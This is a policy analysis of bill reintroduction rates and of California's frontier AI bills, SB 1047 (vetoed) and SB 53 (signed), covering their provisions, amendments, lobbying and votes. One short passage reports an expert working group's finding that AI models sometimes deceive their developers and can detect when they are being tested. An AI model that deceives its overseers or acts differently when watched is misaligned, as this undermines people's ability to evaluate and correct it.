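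Recycled bills did worse at every stage. The coefficients were −0.12 for getting out of committee, −0.17 for passing the House and −0.24 for becoming law. The last coefficient multiplies the odds by about 0.79, so if a new bill has a 5% chance of becoming law, an otherwise identical bill on its second introduction has about a 4% chance, and one on its fourth has about 2.5%.

Reintroduced bills can pass at a lower rate than new ones even if reintroduction does them no harm. Suppose that members introduce 100 new bills, of which ten have a 50% chance of passing and the other 90 have none. On average, five become law, a rate of 5%. If members reintroduce the remaining 95, only five of those have any chance, and on average 2.5 pass, a rate of 2.6%. The rate falls because half of the strong bills have already passed, even though no bill's chances have changed.

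Some sponsors also don't try very hard to pass the bills they reintroduce. A legislative aide told González-Aller that the office put less work into finding cosponsors for a returning bill it did not expect to advance. Representative Samuel Stratton introduced a bill on free broadcasting time for federal candidates four times between 1979 and 1987, and it never got further than a subcommittee hearing. A member can use such a bill to take a public position, but counting these bills makes the average passage rate lower than the rate for sponsors who are seriously trying to pass a law.

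*Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025), which matched the text of House bills from 2003 to 2023, finds that members are more likely to reintroduce a failed bill if it had many cosponsors, especially ones who signed on early or sat on the relevant committee. Public and media attention also makes reintroduction more likely. The bills that return therefore probably had more support than most failed bills, and a typical failed bill has even worse prospects than González-Aller's figures for recycled bills suggest.

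Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005) complained in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* that researchers mostly study enacted laws and controversial bills, and so know little about the great majority of bills, which disappear. They drew a stratified random sample of 60 policy proposals from the Congress of 1989–90, counting identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal, even across several Congresses. Most of the proposals were on the agenda for only a short time.

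This is the better design for estimating how often ideas survive, because it doesn't start with ideas that survived. But if about 5% of proposals became law, a simple random sample of 60 would contain only about three successes, too few to show what successful proposals have in common.

### Successes that the counts miss

González-Aller's test is deliberately strict, and it misses many bills that do return. It would miss SB 53, because Senator Wiener gave that bill a different title from SB 1047. It also misses bills that a different sponsor reintroduces. Patricia Schroeder, a Democrat, first introduced the Child Support Responsibility Act, and Nancy Johnson, a Republican, reintroduced it after Republicans took control of the House.

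Studies of House bills can also miss policies that become law through Senate bills. Sponsors of a bill on screening newborn babies introduced it in both chambers in three successive Congresses without getting any committee action. In the fourth, the House committee took up its version, but the Senate version became law, so a study of House bills would record four failures.

Many bills also become law inside other bills. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* describes a study that compared bill texts from two decades of lawmaking. About half of all the bills that became law were "hitchhikers", complete bills that Congress inserted into other bills. If the same proportion held for González-Aller's period, the success rate would be about 10% instead of 5%. Sponsors of hitchhikers were much more likely to belong to the minority party or to hold no leadership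 post, so counting only stand-alone laws understates these members' effectiveness.

Between 1996 and 2008, members of Congress introduced more than twenty bills on mental health parity, the requirement that insurers cover mental illness like other conditions. Parity finally passed in the same act as the government's bailout of the financial system. The bailout was unpopular, and congressional leaders used parity to make it more attractive.

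PoliSciData's *How Policy Ideas Travel Through Legislation* summarises work by John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp, who found that successful laws often draw on text from several failed drafts. This makes a single success rate hard to define, because a law that borrows from four failed bills could count as one success or four. Shared wording also doesn't prove that the important part survived, since a drafter can copy a bill's definitions and leave out the main duty it would have imposed.

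### What happens after a presidential veto

Cameron studied all 434 presidential vetoes between 1945 and 1992. Presidents vetoed about 2% of the bills Congress passed, but up to 20% of very important ones when the other party controlled Congress.

Congress tried to override about half of regular vetoes, which exclude those issued after it adjourned, and about 45% of those attempts succeeded. So more than a fifth of these bills became law without being reintroduced. Congress mostly revised vetoed bills only on the most important subjects, since a veto usually ends a less important one.

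Averages over all vetoes hide this difference, because trivial bills heavily outnumber important ones. Cameron gives two examples from June 1947. President Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, one of the most important labour laws of the century, and a week later vetoed a bill to benefit the guardian of a single child. Each counts as one veto in the average. Congress overrode the first within three days and never challenged the second.

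The evidence is less certain on how often important bills eventually pass after a veto. Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of old student notes on Cameron's book, reports that bargaining rarely broke down over important bills and that Congress made concessions in 80% of the bills it passed again. The notes carry a warning that they may be inaccurate, so the 80% is only a rough guide. The figure also covers only bills that Congress passed a second time, so it doesn't measure how many vetoed bills got that far.

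Gilmour is more sceptical, concluding that step-by-step bargaining after a veto is occasional and seldom concerns important bills. But his twelve veto chains all contain at least two vetoes, so they exclude any bill that was vetoed once and then signed in revised form, the pattern of SB 1047 and SB 53. They therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a single veto leads to a law.

The period a study covers can also reverse its result. The first President Bush vetoed family leave in 1990 and 1992, so a study ending with his presidency would count two failures, while one that ran a year longer would also count a success.

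These figures are all federal. Cameron and McCarty suggested in 2004 that researchers had much more to learn from the fifty states, and several counts are available for California.

### California's returning bills

In 2025, California legislators introduced more than 2,000 bills. CalMatters' *Zombie bills* identified at least 80 of them, or about 4%, as similar to bills that Newsom or an earlier governor had vetoed. Its reporters relied on the legislature's bill analyses, so they missed any similarity that the analysts had not noted. About a quarter of the 80 had support from prominent labour groups, and almost as many had business backing.

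That 4% is a share of new bills, and it only roughly indicates what share of vetoed bills return. Newsom vetoed 189 bills in 2024. Even if all 80 returning bills had come from that group, 109 would not have come back the following year. Some of the 80 were older, which raises the number that did not return, but any returns the reporters missed would lower it.

Supporters of a vetoed bill in California have little choice but to reintroduce it. Nearly all of the 189 vetoed bills had enough support for an override, yet the legislature last overrode a veto in 1979. Reintroduced bills may not get a hearing. When James Gallagher, the Assembly's Republican leader, reintroduced a bill on visiting relatives in health facilities during pandemics, no committee heard it.

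CalMatters' *Gavin Newsom cited 3 main reasons in his vetoes this year* (2025) reported that Newsom vetoed 123 of the 917 bills that reached him, or 13.4%. He had vetoed six of those 123 bills before. He called two of them, on farmworkers' heat-illness claims and on nursing degrees at community colleges, "nearly identical" to the earlier versions and gave the same reasons for rejecting them. But he signed a bill on foreign labour contractors after its author, Ash Kalra, narrowed it to farmworkers in response to an earlier veto. Kalra said the bill had taken seven years.

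Six returning bills were vetoed again, but not all of the other 74 became law. Gallagher's bill, for example, never reached the governor. Lawmakers can also persist for a long time without changing a governor's mind. CalMatters found that Newsom had vetoed "substantially similar" bills on the diversity of his appointees six times in a row.

### The 75% figure from 2019

Returning bills did much better when the governor changed. Newsom succeeded Jerry Brown in January 2019. According to a list by the lobbyist Chris Micheli in Fox and Hounds Daily (2019), Newsom signed 66 bills that year whose earlier versions Brown had vetoed, including a ban on private prisons and a later start to the school day. He vetoed another 22 such bills, so he signed 75% of the 88.

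This rate looks very high because it covers only bills that legislators had already passed a second time, so it should be compared with the rate for other bills that reach a governor. Newsom vetoed 13.4% of those in 2025. The bills that Brown had rejected faced a 25% veto rate, nearly twice as high, even under a new governor.

The 75% also leaves out every vetoed bill that did not reach Newsom's desk. Some of the earlier versions on Micheli's list date from 2011, Brown's first year back in office, so the right denominator would be all the bills Brown vetoed from then until 2018 that had not since become law. If there were 600 of them, a number used only for illustration, the 66 signatures would amount to 11%. The next table shows how much the result depends on the denominator, though only its first row uses a real count.

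| Vetoed bills in the comparison | Signed by Newsom in 2019 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 88, those that reached his desk | 66 | 75% |
| 200 (invented) | 66 | 33% |
| 600 (invented) | 66 | 11% |
| 1,000 (invented) | 66 | 6.6% |

The larger numbers are plausible. At the pace of Newsom's vetoes in 2024 and 2025, a governor would veto about 1,000 to 1,500 bills in eight years. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the list covers only 2019, and some bills absent that year may have passed later.

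### A starting estimate for a prominent bill

Important bills can have a good chance of passing even when the average rate is low. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 vetoed bills, 950 are minor and 50 are prominent. If 4% of the minor bills and 50% of the prominent ones eventually pass, the total is 38 plus 25, or 63 laws, for an overall rate of 6.3%.

González-Aller also found that prominent bills were more likely to become law. A mention in the *Congressional Quarterly Almanac*, a yearly review of Congress, had a coefficient of 2.48, which multiplies the odds of becoming law by about twelve. That would raise a 5% chance to about 39%. The true effect of prominence is probably smaller, because the almanac's editors write at the end of the year and are more likely to cover a bill if it has passed.

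Whether a vetoed bill returns and becomes law depends on whether someone introduces a recognisable successor, whether the legislature passes it, and whether the governor signs it. No study gives all three rates for prominent state bills, so the figures below are judgements informed by the evidence above. They cover one two-year session after the veto.

| Step | Cautious | Central | Favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
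| A successor bill appears | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| The legislature passes it | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| The governor signs it | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| All three | 15% | 34% | 54% |

A prominent bill is likely to have a successor because it usually has organised backers with the resources to try again. The legislature has already passed a version of the bill once, but its members may be unwilling to spend time on one that could be vetoed again. The favourable figure for a signature comes from Newsom's first year, so it suits a bill that comes back under a new governor. A sponsor who sends the same text to the governor who vetoed it should use a figure below the cautious one.

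California's experience with frontier AI should raise the estimate only a little. If the central estimate carries as much weight as six earlier cases with two successes, adding SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, raises it from 33% to 43% (three out of seven). Including this case is fair because SB 1047 was prominent before anyone knew that a successor would pass. Choosing a case because it succeeded would bias the estimate upward.

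These figures count any recognisable successor that becomes law, even one that has lost its strictest duties, so the chance that a particular duty survives is lower. The figures also apply only to bills that both chambers have passed. For an AI bill that died in committee, the 5% to 10% success rate for ordinary bills in Congress is a better starting estimate, adjusted somewhat upward if the bill had many cosponsors or attracted wide public attention.

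## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed?

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a month after both chambers had passed it. His veto message objected that the bill picked out AI models by their size and cost instead of by the danger they posed. That cannot be the whole reason, because a year later he signed a successor, SB 53, with the same computing threshold. More likely, he doubted that the danger was well enough established to justify a risk to California's AI industry. Companies, investors and members of Congress had warned him about that risk all summer.

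### What the bill would have done

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A start-up that spent $2 million adapting someone else's model would therefore have had no duties as a developer.

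The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if committed by a person. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

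Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down quickly and write a safety and security protocol. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, not copies other people had downloaded. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied. The developer had to publish a redacted version.

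The bill's most demanding rule barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No state agency had to approve the release. But if something went wrong, a court could examine whether the developer had taken reasonable care. It would consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

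The bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model.

Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sued for damages, court orders and civil penalties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

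The bill would have protected whistleblowers, including those who reported dangers from models too small for its other rules. It would have set up a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance. It also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but only if the legislature later funded it.

### What the August amendments removed

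On 15 August 2024, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted changes in an Assembly committee that made the bill less strict, as the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported. He dropped a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and had developers send their safety protocols to the Attorney General instead. He removed the perjury penalty that developers could have faced for false statements to the state. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar duty to take reasonable care.

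Wiener wanted to get the bill through the Assembly and to meet the objections of the AI company Anthropic. In a July letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, the company had proposed that the bill hold developers responsible for catastrophes instead of letting the state police them before any harm occurred. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the original. It judged that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It still disliked the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before any harm and thought the deadline for reporting incidents was too short.

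The amendments did much less to win over other critics. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called them "more about optics than substance". Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two California Democrats in the US House, acknowledged the improvements but still asked the Assembly not to pass the bill. They supported CalCompute, the whistleblower protection and the public reporting. But they objected to the core of the bill because they thought methods for testing AI models were too undeveloped to support such a restrictive law. They also feared developers would stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download.

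### The votes and the two coalitions

The Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Assembly passed a milder, amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting. The Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9, with eight more votes against the bill than in May.

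One reason is that the opposition organised late. In a letter dated 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren told Wiener that she had not expected the bill to move quickly (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Anthropic partly blamed the bill's backers because it thought they had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary burdens until very late in the process.

| | For the bill | Against the bill |
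|---|---|---|
| AI companies | xAI and its founder Elon Musk; Anthropic, with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Investors and business groups | | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, US Chamber of Commerce |
| Academics | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Lawrence Lessig | Fei-Fei Li, Russell Wald |
| Politicians | Scott Wiener and three Senate coauthors | Nancy Pelosi and eight other House Democrats from California |
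| Campaign groups and unions | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, National Organization for Women | |

The three groups at the start of the last row sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped develop and promote it. They had different interests. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which relied on anonymous sources among the supporters, CalCompute was the idea of Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared. The actors' union worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their work.

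Supporters presented the bill as modest. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it did not require a licence. Wiener said it mostly turned the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of safe development but wanted Congress to write the rules. It argued that weapons risks are a national security matter, that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts, and that companies might leave California. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be the better regulator but doubted that Congress would act in time. This was the companies' main disagreement, since both expected frontier models to need some rules.

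Meta and many start-ups were more worried about liability. According to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024), they said they would stop building AI or leave the state if they could be sued over what other people did with their models.

### What Newsom wrote

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote mostly about which models the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would have to meet strict standards even when it did something basic. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and flexible enough to keep up with it.

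Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, because a law based on risk could cover a dangerous small model and exempt a harmless use of a large one. But Wiener could not have turned SB 1047 into that kind of law by adjusting a threshold.

Newsom accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and bad actors should face severe, enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in regulating national security risks. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only law might be justified, especially if Congress did nothing.

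Newsom did not discuss the audits, the shutdown duty, the incident reports, the whistleblower protection or the penalties. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models only when describing the bill. A sponsor who wanted to try again would therefore know that he was open to a frontier law, but not which duties he would accept.

The veto message ended with an offer to work with the legislature and outside experts on a better approach. The same day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) named three advisers who would help develop it and said that Newsom would return to the subject in the next session. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill and whose own AI start-up had raised $230 million, as Fortune (2024) reported.

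### Was the design the problem?

Newsom had found a real weakness, because the bill could have stopped covering models of a given capability as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold every year, but it could not have lowered the $100 million minimum, which would have risen with inflation. If a training run cost $120 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could train an equally capable model for $60 million, and the bill would not cover it.

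Lowering the minimum was the obvious remedy, but it would have brought in the smaller companies that opponents said they wanted to protect. Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody on either side had opposed the bill for being too lenient on small models. That is probably an exaggeration, but opponents did not ask for a lower minimum in their main letters. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted compliance to be easier for small firms.

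The objection about use is weaker. The bill was meant to stop people from using a general model to make a weapon or attack a power grid, and those people will not register their project as a high-risk use. As Astral Codex Ten argued, a terrorist group that adapts a model is unlikely to follow California's rules, so a law that regulates only the final use does little about this danger.

If the design of SB 1047 was the real obstacle, it is also hard to explain why Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and has no test based on how people use a model. He may have thought a crude threshold mattered less if crossing it meant publishing a document rather than facing a possible ban on release and a $30 million penalty. That is reasonable, but it would make the weight of the duties the real problem, and his veto message did not discuss that.

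Newsom could also have asked for changes earlier. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said he would have welcomed this input from the governor's office while there was still time to amend the bill. Only Wiener's side is on record. But Newsom did sometimes negotiate before a bill reached him. When he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that weekend, he said its backers had turned down several amendments he had offered.

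### Pressure from industry and from Congress

Many of the bill's supporters blamed the veto on the technology industry's influence. OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator all had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune (2024), and Meta held events to rally start-ups against it. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reported that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a 2021 attempt to recall him. One of them, the investor Ron Conway, apparently lobbied against SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten.

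Newsom faced unusual pressure from his own party to veto the bill. On 15 August, eight House Democrats from California wrote to him and asked him to veto it if it passed. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, also publicly opposed it. Their opposition made a veto easier for Newsom to defend, since nobody could say that only companies and Republicans opposed the bill.

Parts of his message resemble the letter from Lofgren and Eshoo. They had written that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis and dealt with speculative rather than demonstrable misuse. This argument seems to have persuaded him, since he asked for rules based on empirical evidence, but he refused their request that California leave the subject to Congress.

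The lobbying and donations are weaker evidence that the industry influenced the veto than they may seem. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in the first half of 2024, but that covered dozens of bills besides SB 1047. The recall donations came three years before the veto, and wealthy donors give to governors for many reasons. Newsom also signed bills that the industry had fought, such as SB 976, which restricts addictive social media feeds for children. Trade groups representing Meta, Google and others had opposed it.

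Anyone who attributes the veto to industry power has to explain why the industry won this fight but lost the other one, and why companies that lobbied against the same bill in the legislature lost in both chambers. Lobbying may have influenced Newsom more than legislators because he was more willing to believe lobbyists' claims about the state's economy.

Astral Codex Ten mentions a rumour, which it calls conspiratorial, that Pelosi opposed the bill to deny Wiener a success because he might run against her daughter for her seat in Congress. Pelosi's stated concern about innovation and her many supporters in the technology industry are enough to explain her position.

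### The governor's own calculation

The best evidence of Newsom's thinking is what he said before he decided. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported his remarks on the bill at a San Francisco technology conference on 17 September. He said that California dominated AI and that he did not want to lose that. He was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He worried that signing the wrong bills over several years could badly damage the state's competitiveness, and he was also concerned about the effect on developers of open models.

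Newsom still seemed undecided. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had just watched two AI experts argue for opposite decisions, and that with a bill like this, much depended on who had called him last. Wiener therefore had no clear signal of what Newsom would accept, which makes the veto hard to explain as a blame game.

At the conference, Newsom talked mainly about the state's lead in AI and the effect on open models. In his veto message twelve days later, he wrote mainly about thresholds and uses and did not mention open models. Both times he called for better evidence and raised concerns about innovation, so those two reasons deserve more weight than his complaint about model size, which may have been a more presentable justification for a decision he had made on other grounds.

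Newsom had also signed 17 other AI bills in the 30 days before the veto, on subjects such as deepfakes and children's safety, so he could reject the most disputed bill and still present California as the leading regulator of AI. He appointed experts and promised to return to the subject, which gave supporters a reason to keep working with him and gave companies another year without binding rules.

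Political calculation alone does not explain why Newsom vetoed the bill, because he could also have presented signing it as good politics. Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, and the actors' union wanted him to sign it. To explain the veto, we also need to know which groups mattered most to him. His own remarks suggest that he cared most about keeping AI companies in California.

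Newsom's own judgement is difficult to separate from the lobbying. Opponents told him that companies would leave, and he said he feared losing them. He may have believed this already, or they may have convinced him. Records of his calls and his staff's advice from September 2024 would help settle the question.

### Why the legislature did not override him

Overriding the veto required two thirds of each chamber, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The California State Senate's *Senate Supplemental File* (2024) lists the 27-vote requirement for other vetoed bills. SB 1047 had received 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, so Wiener would have had to keep all 48 and win over six more members. This was numerically possible, since 15 Assembly members had not voted.

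Members who had avoided voting on the bill in August had even less reason to vote to override the veto. Most legislators were Democrats, and they would have had to override a governor of their own party over a bill that Pelosi opposed. Regular voting had also finished at the end of August, and the deadline for an override was 30 November.

California's legislature had not overridden a governor's veto since 1979, even when the vetoed bill had passed with two-thirds majorities. Supporters of SB 1047 had a better chance with a new bill, since Newsom had written that he wanted one.

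## What had changed when California signed SB 53?

Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The governor, the bill's author and the computing threshold were the same. The biggest change was in developers' duties. SB 1047 would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whereas SB 53 mainly makes them publish how they manage such risks and then follow their own plan. Newsom also had a report from experts he had picked, and his staff had helped negotiate the text.

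### The governor's working group

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead the group. Li had opposed SB 1047. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Chayes was a dean at UC Berkeley. The group published a draft on 18 March 2025, invited comments and released the final version on 17 June.

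Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers should use evidence from simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past industries, as well as from harms that have already happened. This mattered because Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence and opponents had called the risks speculative. Nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. On this view, the absence of a catastrophe so far is not a good enough reason to reject a frontier law, though the report did not argue for or against any bill.

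The group still thought the evidence on the worst risks was inconclusive, so most of its recommendations were ways of collecting more. It wanted developers to disclose their safety practices, their security against theft of model weights, and the tests they run before release. Companies were disclosing little of this. In a 2024 index the group cited, major developers scored an average of 31% for transparency about reducing risks.

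The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Disclosure covers only what a developer knows and chooses to look for, so the group also wanted outsiders to assess the models. Outside assessors are more numerous and varied than a company's staff, and they have less reason to please it. Many companies' terms of service let them ban researchers who expose safety flaws, so the group suggested legal protection for that research. It also suggested protecting whistleblowers who report dangerous conduct that violates company policy but not the law.

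The group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so. It said the list of reportable events should start narrow, because an overly broad one could make serious cases hard to spot, and the state could widen it later.

The group distinguished four things a legal threshold could measure: the size of the developer, the cost of training, the model's tested abilities, and its impact, such as how many people use it. The group said legislators should choose a measure that fits the law's purpose and be able to replace it. It cautioned against general thresholds based on company size, because a small company like China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model.

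### What the experts said was new

According to the group, developers had found since the veto that models could solve harder problems if they used more computing while answering, and AI agents had become better at multi-step tasks. The companies' own safety reports had also become more worrying. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test.

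The group also cited growing evidence that models sometimes deceive their developers and can often detect when someone is testing them, though it described these effects as benign so far. It said evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown even in the three months between its draft and final reports.

These findings strengthened the case for some kind of frontier AI law, but one weakened the case for the threshold in SB 53. DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach a given level of performance with less computing power than before, which made Newsom's complaint about relying on a model's size more persuasive in 2025 than when he vetoed SB 1047.

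### How a small bill grew

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*. By February it was largely a whistleblower bill that also revived CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. MultiState reported some disappointment among safety advocates that it left out reporting and audits. The Senate passed this version by 37 votes to 0 on 28 May. The vote is weak evidence of support for frontier rules because the bill did not yet contain the main ones.

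Wiener added the amendments on 8 July, three weeks after the working group's final report. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, announced that they would write the group's recommendations into law. The sponsors' letter of support, reproduced in the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), paired the main provisions with passages from the report.

The bill was at its strictest in July. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills will advance. It came out on 29 August with its audit requirement gone, and Wiener amended it again on 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the main cuts since July:

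- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- The revenue threshold for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and would send confidential summaries to the state instead.

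A less noticeable edit greatly narrowed the incidents developers had to report. The July draft would have required them to report the theft of model weights if it could lead to safety risks. San Francisco Public Press compared the drafts and found that, after 5 September, the bill required a report only if the theft caused death or injury.

Two late changes made the bill stricter. One lowered the number of deaths or injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50, after the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, questioned the higher figure. The other required frontier developers below the revenue threshold to publish a basic report on each new model.

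It is unclear who asked for which change. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had been involved, but his office would not say who wrote each edit. At a September hearing transcribed by CalMatters, supporters also described the last amendments as the result of negotiations with the governor's administration. This differed from 2024, when Wiener said he had received no such guidance.

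The Assembly passed the final version of SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 on 12 September, compared with 48 to 16 for SB 1047. The Senate approved it the next day by 29 to 8, almost the same as the earlier bill's 30 to 9. The concessions may have won votes in the Assembly, but the legislature had passed the tougher bill too.

### The two bills compared

The $10 million penalty in the list above comes from the July draft of SB 53, not from SB 1047. The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as Newsom signed it.

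| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | More than 10^26 operations | Computing test kept, cost test dropped |
| Company size | No test | Heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue | New |
| Updating the definitions | A state agency could change the computing threshold | A state department advises the legislature | Weakened |
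| Safety document | Detailed protocol before training; Attorney General could see the full text | Published framework; no state power to inspect redacted parts | Weakened |
| Limit on release | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None, beyond following the company's own framework | Dropped |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | None | Dropped |
| Report on each new model | None | Public report at release | New |
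| Risks from internal use | Ban on use at unreasonable risk, beyond training and testing | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months | Ban dropped, summaries new |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | Disclosure of any use of outside assessors | Dropped |
| Liability for harm | Attorney General could sue for damages after a violation | No new liability | Dropped |
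| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Mostly weakened |
| Incident reports from the public | None | State must accept them | New |
| Whistleblowers | Broad protection, including for some smaller models | Employees in safety roles at frontier developers | Weakened |
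| Large computing clusters | Checks on customers | None | Dropped |
| State board | Board of Frontier Models | None | Dropped |
| Public computing | Plan for CalCompute, if funded | Plan for CalCompute, if funded | Kept |

Most of the dropped provisions would have let someone outside the company decide whether it was being careful enough. An auditor could have done so every year, and a court after a disaster. Under SB 53, the state can punish a company for breaking its own safety framework but not for writing a poor one.

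### Who moved

Anthropic changed its position the most. It had given SB 1047 only guarded support, but on 8 September 2025 it became the first large AI company to back SB 53, as KQED reported. Anthropic (2025) said the new bill relied on disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". It also warned that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their voluntary safety programmes. It wanted some parts of the bill to be stronger, with more detail about tests and more power for regulators to update the rules.

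In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had a federal commitment, so the proposal might have left it with no new duties. The final law includes a much narrower version, which lets the state accept a federal rule in place of its own incident reports only if that rule is at least as strict.

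The companies campaigned less openly against SB 53 than they had against SB 1047. Google took no public position. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the companies made their case mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspaper articles. San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations registered against SB 1047. The Senate's final analysis of SB 53 lists eight opponents, though some groups had not yet responded to the last amendments. Meta did launch a super PAC, a political fund, to resist state regulation, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another.

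The remaining opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies. In a joint letter with another trade group, they argued that the bill should cover dangerous models regardless of the developer's size, and quoted the working group's warning about size thresholds. They also wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, and called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

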